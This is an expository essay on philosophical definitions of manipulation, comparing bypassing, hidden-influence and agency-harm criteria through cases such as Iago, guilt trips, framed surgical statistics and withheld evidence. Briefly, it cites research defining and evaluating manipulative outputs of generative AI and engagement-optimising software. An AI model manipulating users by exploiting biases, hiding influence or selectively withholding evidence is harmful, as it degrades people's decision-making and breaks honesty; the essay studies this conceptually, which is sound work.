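# Defining manipulation by its effect on rational agency: bypassing and outcome criteria and the charge that they are too broad

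## What a definition of manipulation has to tell apart

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, feelings or choices that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find suspect. Its exact definition is disputed. The word comes from the Latin for hand and originally meant handling, as when an orthopaedist manipulates a fracture. According to Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the psychological sense is first recorded in English in 1828, and philosophical papers on its meaning began to appear only in the 1970s. Much of the early interest came from medical ethics, because manipulation seems to undermine a patient's consent to treatment. The debate on nudges added to that interest, as online platforms and AI chatbots have done more recently. Nudges are deliberate changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria, that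 steer people without removing options or making any of them much more difficult or expensive to choose.

Many definitions of manipulation focus on what happens in the person being influenced, called the target. Under the bypassing criterion, influence is manipulative when it does not go through the target's reflective deliberation. Under the agency-harm criterion, it is manipulative when it makes the target worse at recognising and responding to reasons. Critics object that these criteria also cover much that is not manipulation, such as trusted advice or a vivid warning. The strength of this objection depends on several distinctions that discussions of manipulation often blur.

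### Between persuasion and coercion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y. He has tried and failed to persuade her with reasons, and he is unwilling to use force. He might still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty about Y, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgement, or let her know that he will sulk. Each of these could reasonably be called manipulation, though on the surface they have little in common. The obvious similarity is that none of them is rational persuasion, which gives the target reasons or evidence to assess, or coercion, which would take something like a threat Tonya could not resist.

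Manipulation can be placed on a continuum between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a certain drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such cases, where the patient is neither convinced nor forced, as manipulation.

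Cohen thinks this continuum of pressure is often irrelevant and, where relevant, inaccurate. Someone who mentions their preferred option first, knowing that order affects choice, puts no pressure on anybody. Where there is pressure, the amount does not reliably match the category. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, while a rich man who likes to toy with people offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist, yet the threat is what we call coercive. A defender of the continuum could reply that threats and offers belong on separate scales, but that gives up the single scale on which manipulation was supposed to have a place.

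Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, reports that the predominant classification in bioethics treated manipulation as "everything in between" rational persuasion and coercion. This very mixed category includes a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a hard day. Few people would say that either is manipulating anyone. Blumenthal-Barby therefore calls the category "nonargumentative influence" rather than manipulation.

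Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, further object that a negative definition is only as clear as the terms it excludes, and that philosophers do not understand coercion or persuasion very well as types of influence. The negative definition also does not explain what Irving's tactics have in common. That requires a feature that manipulation has and that coercion and persuasion lack.

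Writers on AI usually give a positive definition of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes to many experts the view that manipulation is influencing someone, in order to achieve a goal, without that person's full awareness or understanding. This fits guilt trips poorly, since their targets often know what is going on. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulative AI outputs as those likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting cognitive biases and mental short cuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The paper uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term that covers both manipulation and rational persuasion. This differs from the philosophers' usage mostly in wording, since both contrast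 manipulation with *rational* persuasion. The paper also concedes that the contrast is hard to sustain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client's body at the same time.

### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia separates two questions. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, if not, when and why it is. The answer to one constrains the answer to the other. If manipulation is every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then argument is almost the only decent way to influence people. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion, and anyone who rejects it must also reject one of the two premises.

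Most philosophers reject an absolute prohibition on manipulation. An interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is seems justified, but he is still manipulating her. Some say manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Others say it is wrong only *prima facie*, so that the presumption against it can lapse altogether, as it perhaps does when a dramatist plays on an audience's feelings. On either view, showing that an act was justified does not show that it wasn't manipulation.

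One could try to settle both questions at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Jongepier and Klenk relay an objection from the philosopher Allen Wood. When someone asks what is wrong with a social media service, "it is manipulative" sounds like an informative answer, but it would be much less informative if the word already meant "wrong". Cohen, by contrast, wants a purely descriptive concept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that manipulation is "not even typically bad".

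The flattering husband shows that a definition is too broad if we use "manipulation" only for suspect influence, but if we use the word neutrally, his flattery is just a harmless instance of it. A neutral definition still leaves us to explain what separates the harmless instances from the objectionable ones, which is most of what we wanted a definition to do.

### Too much and too little

A definition of manipulation is over-inclusive when it counts things as manipulation that are not, and under-inclusive when it misses real manipulation. One possible definition is that manipulation is any deliberate influence that works other than through the target's reasoning. Cohen observes that people dress smartly for job interviews to make an impression, and that the impression does not come from argument. This definition would count them all as manipulators, though we would normally say that they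 had dressed appropriately.

Cohen and the philosopher Moti Gorin use the same example of the opposite fault. Jacques believes that without God life has no meaning, and that if life has no meaning he has no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, shows him the most powerful arguments he can find against the existence of God, hoping that Jacques will lose his faith and kill himself. Jacques reflects, accepts the arguments, and kills himself. James influenced Jacques entirely through Jacques's own reasoning, so the trial definition does not count him as a manipulator, though Gorin and Cohen do.

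A reader could insist that James is wicked but not manipulative, in which case the definition is right to exclude him. A counterexample is only as strong as our judgment about the case, and Jongepier and Klenk warn that such judgments may reflect the idiosyncrasies of philosophers from a few rich Western societies. Cohen himself does not think an account is refuted because it fails to give strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, since he expects any account of social life to be somewhat vague. A single borderline case therefore does little to undermine a definition. Misclassifying a whole class of ordinary behaviour is much more serious, and critics claim that the bypassing and agency-harm criteria do this.

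### What "outcome-based" can mean

An outcome criterion is any test that classifies influence by its effect on the target. The term can mislead because writers use it with at least three different effects in mind.

The most permissive criterion is a change in belief or behaviour. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Burtell and Woodside's definition of AI persuasion: "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users". This wording may be adequate for defining persuasion, but as a test for manipulation it would cover every successful geography lesson, because the lesson changes what students believe.

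A second effect is harm to the target's interests. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish direct harm, such as false beliefs or inappropriate emotions, from the indirect harm of what people go on to do, such as overpaying for a product they do not need or sitting at a slot machine for hours. The law can also use harm as a criterion. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

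The remaining sense is impaired rational agency, where the target comes out of the encounter less able to recognise reasons or respond to them. Jongepier and Klenk discuss a closely related effect, loss of autonomy, among their outcome views.

One of these effects can easily occur without another. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, an AI system that persuades people to count calories may bring one user to a healthy weight but harm another who was already underweight, even though both change their behaviour in the same way. Or suppose that Irving makes Tonya distrust her own judgement, but she still does Y out of habit. Her agency is worse off, although her behaviour has not changed and her interests have perhaps not suffered. An objection that defeats one outcome criterion may therefore not apply to the others. For instance, the fact that good teaching changes minds is not an objection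 to the agency-harm criterion.

Jongepier and Klenk raise an objection that applies to all three. People can reach the same end state by many routes, not all of them manipulative. Coercion, for example, also frustrates interests and diminishes autonomy. They conclude that an account of manipulation should include at least some features of the process of influence.

### Process harm and outcome harm

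El-Sayed and colleagues draw a similar-sounding distinction for a different purpose, between *outcome harm* and *process harm*. Outcome harm results from what people come to believe or do, and process harm results from the manipulative elements in how they were influenced. If an AI system uses good reasons to persuade a person to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder, that is outcome harm without process harm. If a system manipulates someone into an act of violence, both kinds of harm occur. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either may lead to outcome harm.

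El-Sayed and colleagues' claim that manipulation always involves process harm follows from their definition of manipulation, not from experiments. For the same reason, the distinction between process harm and outcome harm cannot help us identify manipulation, because we must already know which elements of an exchange are manipulative before we can say whether it involved process harm. The terms also differ between papers. El-Sayed and colleagues use "process harm" to mean harm to the target's autonomy or cognitive integrity, which is very nearly what Jongepier and Klenk classify as an *outcome*. An author who rejects "outcome-based" definitions may therefore be rejecting the agency-harm criterion or recommending it, depending on whose terms the author is using.

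Akbulut and colleagues adopt the distinction and divide outcome harm into two steps. The manipulation must change a belief or a behaviour, and the change must harm the target's self-interest. In their experiments, they measure the change and treat it as a proxy for the harm. They call this measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments may have produced part of the change.

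### Eight test cases

Any definition that relies on effects has to classify each of the following cases as manipulation or not. Most of the cases come from the Stanford Encyclopedia, and Blumenthal-Barby examines the cigarette packet and the surgeon at length. Subliminal advertising almost certainly does not work the way the first case supposes, but the case is useful as a thought experiment.

1. **The subliminal advertisement.** A cinema flashes the words "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice. The message works as people imagine such messages to work, and members of the audience buy the drink without any deliberation.
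2. **Iago and Othello.** In Shakespeare's play, Iago poses as Othello's friend and uses hints and a planted handkerchief to convince him that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. Othello kills her.
3. **The guilt trip.** A mother makes her grown son feel guilty for spending a holiday elsewhere, or a teenager nags for a new phone until his parents give in. The targets know exactly what is going on.
4. **The smoking warning.** A cigarette packet carries a graphic picture of diseased lungs. It tells smokers nothing that they did not already know.
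5. **The surgeon's framing.** A surgeon who thinks that an operation is best for her patient tells him that 90% of patients survive it. She does not say that 10% die.
6. **The trusted doctor.** A patient takes a drug on the word of a doctor she trusts, without weighing the evidence herself.
7. **Tonya's friend.** Tonya has made an autonomous decision to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning.
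8. **The "watch next" prompt.** Software at a video service tries out many versions of a prompt on its users and keeps the one that makes them watch longest. No human being selected that version.

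## Manipulation as bypassing reflective deliberation

A subliminal advertisement for a soft drink is the easiest case for the bypassing criterion, because the audience's own judgement about the drink plays no part in what they buy.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, recalls two purer cases from the philosophical literature on free will. Harry Frankfurt imagines a man called Black whose equipment can act directly on Jones's brain and determine what Jones chooses. In Alfred Mele's story, a dean wants an academic named Beth to work harder and hires psychologists to brainwash her. They give her the attitudes of a tireless scholar and remove the values that held her back.

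Everyday manipulators have no such equipment, but according to the bypassing criterion they do something similar on a smaller scale, because they influence a person in a way that avoids the person's reflective deliberation. Gorin thinks that if philosophy has a dominant view of manipulation, it is that manipulators always bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. Subverting someone's reasoning differs from bypassing it, and is close to what the agency-harm criterion describes.

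### What the holders of the view claim

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, contrasts manipulation with coercion. Coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves the options as they are and, in words that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from him, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Someone who gives up his shoes to a threatening gang member may be reasoning perfectly well, since the threat has made it dangerous to keep them. Raz thus supplies the positive feature that the purely negative definition lacked.

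The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped introduce the idea of nudges, proposes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) that a statement or action is manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's ability to reflect and deliberate before choosing. The word "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree but leaves open how much engagement is enough. Sunstein objects to manipulation partly because it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and partly because a manipulated choice may serve the manipulator's welfare and not the chooser's. On welfare grounds, he regards the norm against manipulation as a rule of thumb that generally works well, because people know their own interests, but can go badly wrong when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the chooser. The surgeon who mentions only the survival rate might be one example of such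 a manipulator.

Sunstein's later wording is narrower. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his 2025 book, he describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation. A teenager who nags his parents does not trick them or prevent them from deliberating. Under the 2016 test, one could argue that nagging does not engage their deliberation *sufficiently*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sunstein doubts whether the everyday concept has a precise definition, but thinks an approximate one is enough for creating a legal right against manipulation.

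Eric Cave defines *motive manipulation* by the kind of motive it engages. He distinguishes a person's *concerns*, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from *non-concern motives*, which are unconscious. Motive manipulation works by engaging the unconscious ones. In an example that Gorin adapts from Cave, someone who has grudgingly agreed to see a play stirs up his companion's unconscious compulsion to check the stove. She turns back halfway to the theatre, and they miss the play, as he had hoped. She had decided to go, and she never concluded that the stove mattered more. Cave's theory also covers crude behavioural conditioning and what he calls "quasi-hypnotic techniques". He does not say that all manipulation works this way, so a guilt trip that appeals to conscious motives is an objection only to using his account as a general definition.

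Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a general definition of manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". As Klenk (2021) points out in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*, they also require the hiding to succeed. If the Trojans had looked inside the wooden horse, for example, the Greeks would only have attempted to manipulate them. Joel Rudinow had already remarked in 1978 that persuasion and coercion both seem open, whereas manipulation seems "in some way more mysterious", and in 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as influence whose workings the target does not know or understand.

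### What the criterion explains

The most obvious attraction of these views is that they explain why manipulation differs from rational persuasion. Someone who persuades by argument needs the target to think, and the argument fails if the target sees that it is bad. A subliminal message to drink Coke bypasses that thinking, so it would work equally well on someone whose considered opinion was that nobody should drink Coke.

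The criterion also explains why manipulation spoils consent. A patient's signature permits an operation because it expresses the patient's own decision. If a doctor obtains the signature by bypassing the patient's deliberation, it does not express such a decision and so lacks the authority to permit the operation. Medical ethicists often require informed consent to be free of manipulation, though they agree much less about which influences count as manipulative.

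A similar explanation applies to autonomy. On many conceptions, people are autonomous only if they can reflect critically on their own motives and choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that an influence people don't notice would seem to escape that reflection too. Raz's view of autonomy gives the same result for a slightly different reason. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) summarises it as the idea that autonomous people determine the course of their lives by themselves, which makes both coercion and manipulation typical offences against autonomy.

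Klenk rejects the hidden-influence view but credits it with solving what he calls the demarcation dilemma. Suppose the target can see what the influencer is doing. If she goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If she goes along unwillingly, the influencer seems to have coerced her. This may leave no separate category for manipulation. If the influence has to be hidden, the problem does not arise, because the target cannot accept or resist an influence she is unaware of.

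The dilemma may be weaker than it looks. Parents who buy a phone to stop their child's nagging would rather not have bought it, but few people would say that the child coerced them. People can give in reluctantly even when they could have refused. Still, Klenk is surely right that hiddenness accounts for much of the current worry about online platforms, which hold a great deal of information about their users and can use it without anyone noticing.

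Gorin suspects that the bypassing criterion appeals to people partly because they reason that manipulation is morally suspect and rational persuasion is exemplary, so nothing can be both. Since rational persuasion engages the target's reason, they conclude that manipulation must bypass it. But this does not follow if people can sometimes misuse an otherwise exemplary method.

### Three readings of "bypass"

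These writers all discuss influence that avoids deliberation, but they mean different things by "avoids". The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion yields three readings, which give different results for the subliminal advertisement, Iago and the guilt trip.

On the most literal reading, manipulation produces behaviour with *no deliberation* at all. The advertisement qualifies, as would hypnosis if it worked as it does in films. Iago's manipulation of Othello doesn't qualify, because Othello thinks about little except Iago's hints and demands proof before he will believe them. The son who changes his holiday plans because his mother has made him feel guilty has also thought about what to do. None of the ten tactics that Irving tries on Tonya in the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples completely bypasses her deliberation. A definition that excludes Iago and all ten of these tactics hardly captures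 what people ordinarily mean by manipulation.

Another reading is that manipulation *escapes awareness*. This hidden-influence view also covers the advertisement. Whether it covers Iago depends on what has to be hidden. Othello hears the hints and knows about the handkerchief, but he does not know that Iago arranged for it to incriminate Desdemona. That is enough on Ware's formulation, because Othello does not understand how the influence on him works. Iago fits the view more clearly if, as Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield hold, the secrecy lies in the manipulator's intentions, because he wants to destroy Othello while appearing to be his friend.

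This reading fits guilt trips and nagging poorly. The son knows that his mother is trying to make him feel guilty, and why. Whitfield requires only that manipulators use methods that let them deny their intentions. That may fit a mother who merely sighs that the house will be very quiet this year, but not a teenager who has asked for the same phone every day for a month. The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt that the intent behind such tactics must be plausibly deniable for them to work or to count as manipulation.

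A defender could consistently say that nagging and guilt trips are pressure rather than manipulation, but this would exclude a large group of tactics that most people readily call manipulation. Hiddenness is also not enough for manipulation. A nurse who assists at your operation influences what happens to you without your noticing, but as Klenk observes, this doesn't make the nurse a manipulator.

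On the loosest reading, deliberation takes place, but *non-rational factors* enter into it. This is a natural way to understand Raz's phrase about perverting how a person decides. The reading fits the guilt trip well if the son's guilt is out of proportion to anything he has done, because the guilt then counts for more in his decision than it should. It also fits Othello's jealousy. It fits the advertisement if we count non-rational influences on choice that never reach conscious deliberation, although strictly speaking there was no deliberation for them to enter.

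However, the fit is less good than it first appears. Iago also gives Othello apparent evidence. If he had used better forgeries, and Othello had examined them coolly before drawing the obvious conclusion, Iago would still have manipulated him, but no non-rational factor need have entered Othello's deliberation. Nagging raises a different problem. Parents may give in because they are worn out, but they may also reason, perhaps soundly, that buying a phone is better than enduring another month of nagging. The teenager has then made refusing a worse option, and Raz assigns interference with people's options to coercion. Critics add that the non-rational reading is far too broad, since graphic health warnings and smart clothes at an interview also influence people by means other than reasons.

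Sunstein's test resembles this last reading in that some deliberation may take place and still not be enough. Barnhill (2016) questions the test in a commentary on his paper. She accepts that manipulation sometimes undermines reflection and deliberation, but also discusses the manipulation of what she calls "properly nondeliberative responses". Affection is perhaps an example, since people do not normally become fond of each other by deliberating, and it would be odd if they did. Someone who feigns helplessness to make a stranger fond of him may be manipulating her, but it's hard to object that he failed to engage her deliberation, because the matter did not call for any.

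### Manipulating people through their own reasoning

Gorin argues against the bypassing criterion mainly with a case he calls Election. Jones is running for US President and cannot win without the support of religious conservatives, so he regularly quotes Scripture when defending his policies in public, though he is very sceptical that God exists or that Scripture is true. Some religious conservatives vote for him largely because he quotes Scripture. Gorin thinks it plausible that Jones has manipulated them.

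Gorin takes rational capacities to be the abilities to assess and revise beliefs logically, to evaluate options in the light of one's beliefs and values, to adjust these when new information comes in, and to act on one's judgement about what one has most reason to do. The voters use all of these abilities. They hear Jones quote the Bible, infer that he is like them in a way that matters, and conclude that they have a reason to vote for him. Jones is counting on this inference, and would not bother with the quotations if he thought the voters were incapable of it.

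A sincere believer could give the same speeches as Jones to the same people. The voters could deliberate in exactly the same way in both cases, yet only Jones would be manipulating them. The difference therefore cannot lie in whether they deliberated or in whether some non-rational factor disturbed their deliberation. The hidden-influence view can explain the difference, because Jones hides his scepticism and the believer has nothing to hide. But this explanation depends on something beyond the voters' reasoning, namely whether their beliefs about the candidate are true.

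One could argue that Jones doesn't manipulate anyone, perhaps because voters expect candidates to pander to them. This is less plausible the more voters rely on his faith as a reason to trust him. Gorin expects a different reply, that Jones *subverts* the voters' reasoning without bypassing it, since they would probably vote otherwise if they were better informed. This reply keeps a connection between manipulation and reason, but it gives up the claim that manipulation has to bypass reason.

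The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the opposite position in his Erasmus Prize essay, *Erasmus: Sometimes a Spin Doctor is Right* (2012). As his critics summarise it, he argued that influence on a person's decision-making is not manipulative so long as the person's rationality is involved. The position has some appeal, because we can learn to recognise the tricks of an influence that has to pass through our reasoning. In a passage of the essay quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (2013), Dennett describes "an arms race between persuaders and their targets" and says that folk tales about sharp talkers teach children to be on their guard. Such tales would be of no use against an influence that bypasses reasoning.

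*Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* (Kamphorst and Kalis, 2014), a reply to Dennett, argues that his distinction is at best incomplete. Many factors implicitly influence a person's rational decisions, and other people can manipulate these factors and thereby influence which reasons the person endorses. The surgeon's patient illustrates this. He reasons about a true and relevant number, but there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die.

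Such factors are always present, which is a problem for this reply. The surgeon has to state the figure in some form, and if she gives both forms, one has to come first. If the mere presence of these factors made an influence manipulative, nobody could give advice without manipulating. Kamphorst and Kalis conclude, more cautiously, that an appeal to rationality alone cannot separate manipulation from mere influence.

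Deliberate framing is not always innocent just because some framing is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it to a crowded subway car in which a man on his way to a job interview is bound to bump into people. This does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The comparison does not settle whether the surgeon has done anything that needs excusing.

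Gorin has a more extreme counterexample to Dennett's position. Suppose I plan to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To gain your trust, I spend that time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and I criticise other people when they lie. Then I unexpectedly have to leave the country, and I never tell the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later read about the plot in my diary, you could reasonably conclude that I had been manipulating you all along. Yet everything I told you was true, and you had good reason to trust me. This case is less persuasive than Election, because one could also say that I was only preparing to manipulate you. It is hard to find anything wrong with each piece of advice except its purpose.

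### Good reasons and missing evidence

Breakey describes a much more common way to manipulate someone with good reasons. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and gives Bob accurate, relevant reasons for her position. She also knows facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as reasons to doubt that position. She thinks these facts are true but misleading, so she takes care not to mention them.

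Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions for it. The persuader aims to convince the other person of a claim. She sincerely believes that the claim is true and rationally justified. She knows of some correct information that the other person might treat as important evidence against it. She deliberately withholds this information because she fears it will mislead him. Finally, he has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it.

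These conditions exclude much ordinary selectivity. Nobody has time to say everything, so Anna may concentrate on the arguments she considers most important. She may also leave the facts out to avoid wasting time on a red herring, provided she isn't doing it to win Bob over. If Bob already knows the facts, he can bring them up himself. Lawyers and salespeople may give one side of the story because their audiences know they do this. A doctor's position is less clear. Patients expect her to concentrate on the medical evidence, but since she needs their informed consent, they may also expect her to mention anything they would consider relevant.

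Bob deliberates throughout, so Anna has not bypassed his reasoning in the literal sense. Nor has she introduced any non-rational factor, since she gives him only reasons, and ones she considers good. She counts as a manipulator only on the hidden-influence view, because Bob does not realise that she has selected the evidence to produce a particular conclusion. One might object that he could easily have found the facts himself, so the influence was not hidden in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense. Breakey answers a similar objection by saying that Bob "doesn't know what he doesn't know". Persuaders usually present themselves as honest and well informed, so their listeners have little reason to look for omissions.

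Breakey also argues that this can be worse than advertisers' use of jingles and attractive models. If Bob suspects that a jingle has affected him, he can pause and think the matter over. That will not help him with Anna, because she has influenced his thinking itself. Even if his belief is true, it is fragile, because he does not know the full case for and against it and may abandon it as soon as he comes across the missing facts.

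A defender of the bypassing criterion could say that Anna is guilty of something else, such as a lack of candour. But she selects what Bob learns to lead him to the conclusion she wants, and she does so without his knowledge. Most people would call this selection manipulation if she offered no good arguments with it, and it is hard to see why adding them should change that.

### Influence that works against reasoning

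Defenders of the bypassing criterion can try to extend it by proposing that all manipulation is either *reason-bypassing* or *reason-countering*. Blumenthal-Barby divides what she calls nonargumentative influence into these two kinds. Reason-bypassing influence works without engaging the target's reasoning, while reason-countering influence works against that reasoning. Her division does not itself define manipulation, because it also covers innocent influence.

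This handles the guilt trip much better. The son may have concluded, correctly, that he is entitled to spend the holiday with his friends. His mother makes him feel so guilty that he acts against this conclusion, though she does not avoid it or hide what she is doing. Nagging can have the same effect when the parents still think the phone is a bad idea but no longer have the energy to refuse. It does not if they have calculated that peace and quiet are worth the money, since they are acting on their judgement.

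The extension doesn't cover Jones or Anna, since neither wants to counter anyone's reasoning. Jones needs the religious conservatives to draw their conclusion and act on it, and Anna hopes that Bob will follow her arguments carefully to the end. If they are manipulators, the fault must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how well their targets' reasoning can respond to the actual reasons. Gorin later suggests a similar idea when he describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

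## Manipulation as harm to rational agency

The son who gives up his holiday out of guilt has thought about what to do, but probably less well than he would have without his mother's sighs. Under the agency-harm criterion, that makes her influence manipulative. The criterion connects manipulation to reason without claiming that manipulators bypass their targets' reasoning. Jason Hanna, Massimo Renzo and Moti Gorin have each proposed a definition of this kind, and each also includes a condition on the manipulator's intentions. The conditions on effects and intentions need to be separated because a system without intentions could satisfy only the condition on effects.

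### The effect and the intention

Hanna's definition is the simplest. In a 2015 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, "involves the intentional use of nonrational means of influence" that worsen the target's deliberation. The word "intentional" seems to apply only to using the means, so a mother who worsens her son's deliberation by deliberately playing on his guilt would satisfy the definition even if she sincerely believed that guilt would help him think clearly. James, who talked his cousin Jacques out of his faith, would not satisfy it, because he used only arguments.

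Renzo requires more of the manipulator. In a 2025 paper that the encyclopedia also quotes, he writes that manipulation means intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action "in order to induce them to fall short". On this wording, the mother manipulates her son only if she uses guilt in order to make him respond badly to his reasons; using it on purpose is not enough.

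People can fall short by not doing what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, gives an example of each. You might exploit a colleague's insecurity to make him oppose anti-discrimination policies in the office. Or you might persuade him to support the policies, but only as a way to impress the boss. In the second case he supports the policies he should, so anyone who looked only at his behaviour would not notice anything wrong.

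Renzo adds that the manipulator must work through the target's own deliberative faculties. Getting someone drunk or hitting him on the head will make him worse at responding to reasons, but neither is manipulation. Tom Sawyer does manipulate his friends when he pretends to enjoy painting a fence so that they will decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting it.

Gorin's account in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* does not seem to define manipulation by its effect on the target. He describes it as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons" and says that the target's rationality may survive it. He locates the failure in the manipulator's motives and choice of means. Suppose I am trying to persuade you of something and realise halfway through that my argument is unsound. If I am honest, I will typically stop, even if you agree with me and haven't noticed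 the mistake, because I want you to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator who only wants you to be convinced has no such motive for stopping.

The same test explains what is wrong with giving you two months of sensible advice so that you will later believe an enormous lie. The adviser would stop if he learned that you were gullible enough to believe the lie anyway, or too suspicious ever to believe it. Your new beliefs are well supported, but Gorin calls this "normative luck", because the adviser wanted them to be well supported only as a way of winning your trust.

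Paternalistic manipulators come closer to tracking reasons. The surgeon who quotes only the survival rate would stop steering her patient towards the operation if she no longer thought it best for him, so her goal depends on his reasons. Gorin still counts her as a manipulator, because she chose the framing only because it would get him to agree, and it has no bearing on whether agreeing is right.

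Gorin's account is therefore only loosely related to the agency-harm criterion. A person may receive good arguments, reason well about them and reach a true conclusion, but Gorin may still say she was manipulated.

### Dropping the intention

If we remove the intention clauses, we get a pure outcome criterion. Influence that works through a person's deliberation is manipulative if it makes her worse at recognising and responding to reasons, whatever the influencer intended. We can quite easily cut down Hanna's and Renzo's definitions in this way, but not Gorin's, which mostly concerns motives. We could still say that the "watch next" software fails to track reasons, because it keeps whichever prompt makes people watch longest, whether or not they have reason to watch. But that describes how the software selects a prompt, not the prompt's effect on viewers.

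Software of this kind is one of the main reasons for wanting a pure outcome criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it could easily come to influence people in ways we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. Some philosophers respond that such technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". This distinction may not matter to a viewer who can no longer tell when she has watched enough. The pure outcome criterion classifies the influence by its effect on her, so nobody has to decide whether software can intend anything.

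Small children raise a similar problem. We sometimes call them manipulative even when they are too young to have the complicated intentions that some theories require. The pure outcome criterion can count them as manipulative, provided that they affect how their parents reason.

The criterion also accounts for guilt trips and other tactics that the target can see. In one of Gorin's cases, an ambitious man competes for promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, making no secret of what he is doing. During a stressful period she gives in and begins to miss work, and he gets the promotion. The hidden-influence view has trouble explaining why this is manipulation, but the agency-harm criterion readily explains it, because he has made her less able to act on her own judgement that she should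 not drink.

This view does less well with people who manipulate a situation rather than a mind. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, recounts Joel Rudinow's story about Smith, who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. The admitting officer refuses, so Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. The police soon bring him back and suggest that he stay overnight for observation, and the clinic admits him. It seems natural to say that Smith has manipulated the officer as well as the police. But he did not fool the officer, who responded rationally to circumstances Smith had changed so that admitting him became the sensible thing to do. Renzo deliberately leaves such cases aside, and doubts that they are the same kind of thing as misleading someone about what she has reason to do. His example is the use of human shields,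 which gives the enemy a good reason not to shoot.

The most serious problem with dropping intention appears in three cases that Renzo constructs for another purpose. In *Bomb*, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb and kill many innocent people. Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill him. In *Bomb II*, an optical illusion caused by odd lighting in the building gives her equally strong evidence for the same false conclusion. In *Bomb III*, Al honestly and reasonably believes that Clint is about to detonate the bomb, and so tells her.

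*Bomb* and *Bomb III* look the same to Bianca. She reasons and acts the same way in both, so a criterion based only on what happens to her must classify them the same way. Yet Al manipulates her in one and makes an honest mistake in the other. Someone designing a warning system might accept this result, since Bianca needs correcting equally urgently in either case, but the designer would then be using "manipulation" to mean something closer to "being misled".

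### The target's own reasons and the objective ones

It is also unclear whether the criterion counts Bianca as manipulated in both *Bomb* and *Bomb III* or in neither. If the relevant reasons are those her evidence gives her, she responded to them impeccably, and the criterion fails to count the deliberate deception as manipulation. If they are the reasons the facts give her, she failed to respond to the most important one, Clint's innocence. The criterion then counts the deception as manipulation, but also Al's honest mistake.

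The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to all three definitions. Philosophers distinguish objective, subjective, moral, prudential and several other kinds of reasons, and we can't really evaluate the claim that manipulation interferes with reasons until we know which kinds are meant.

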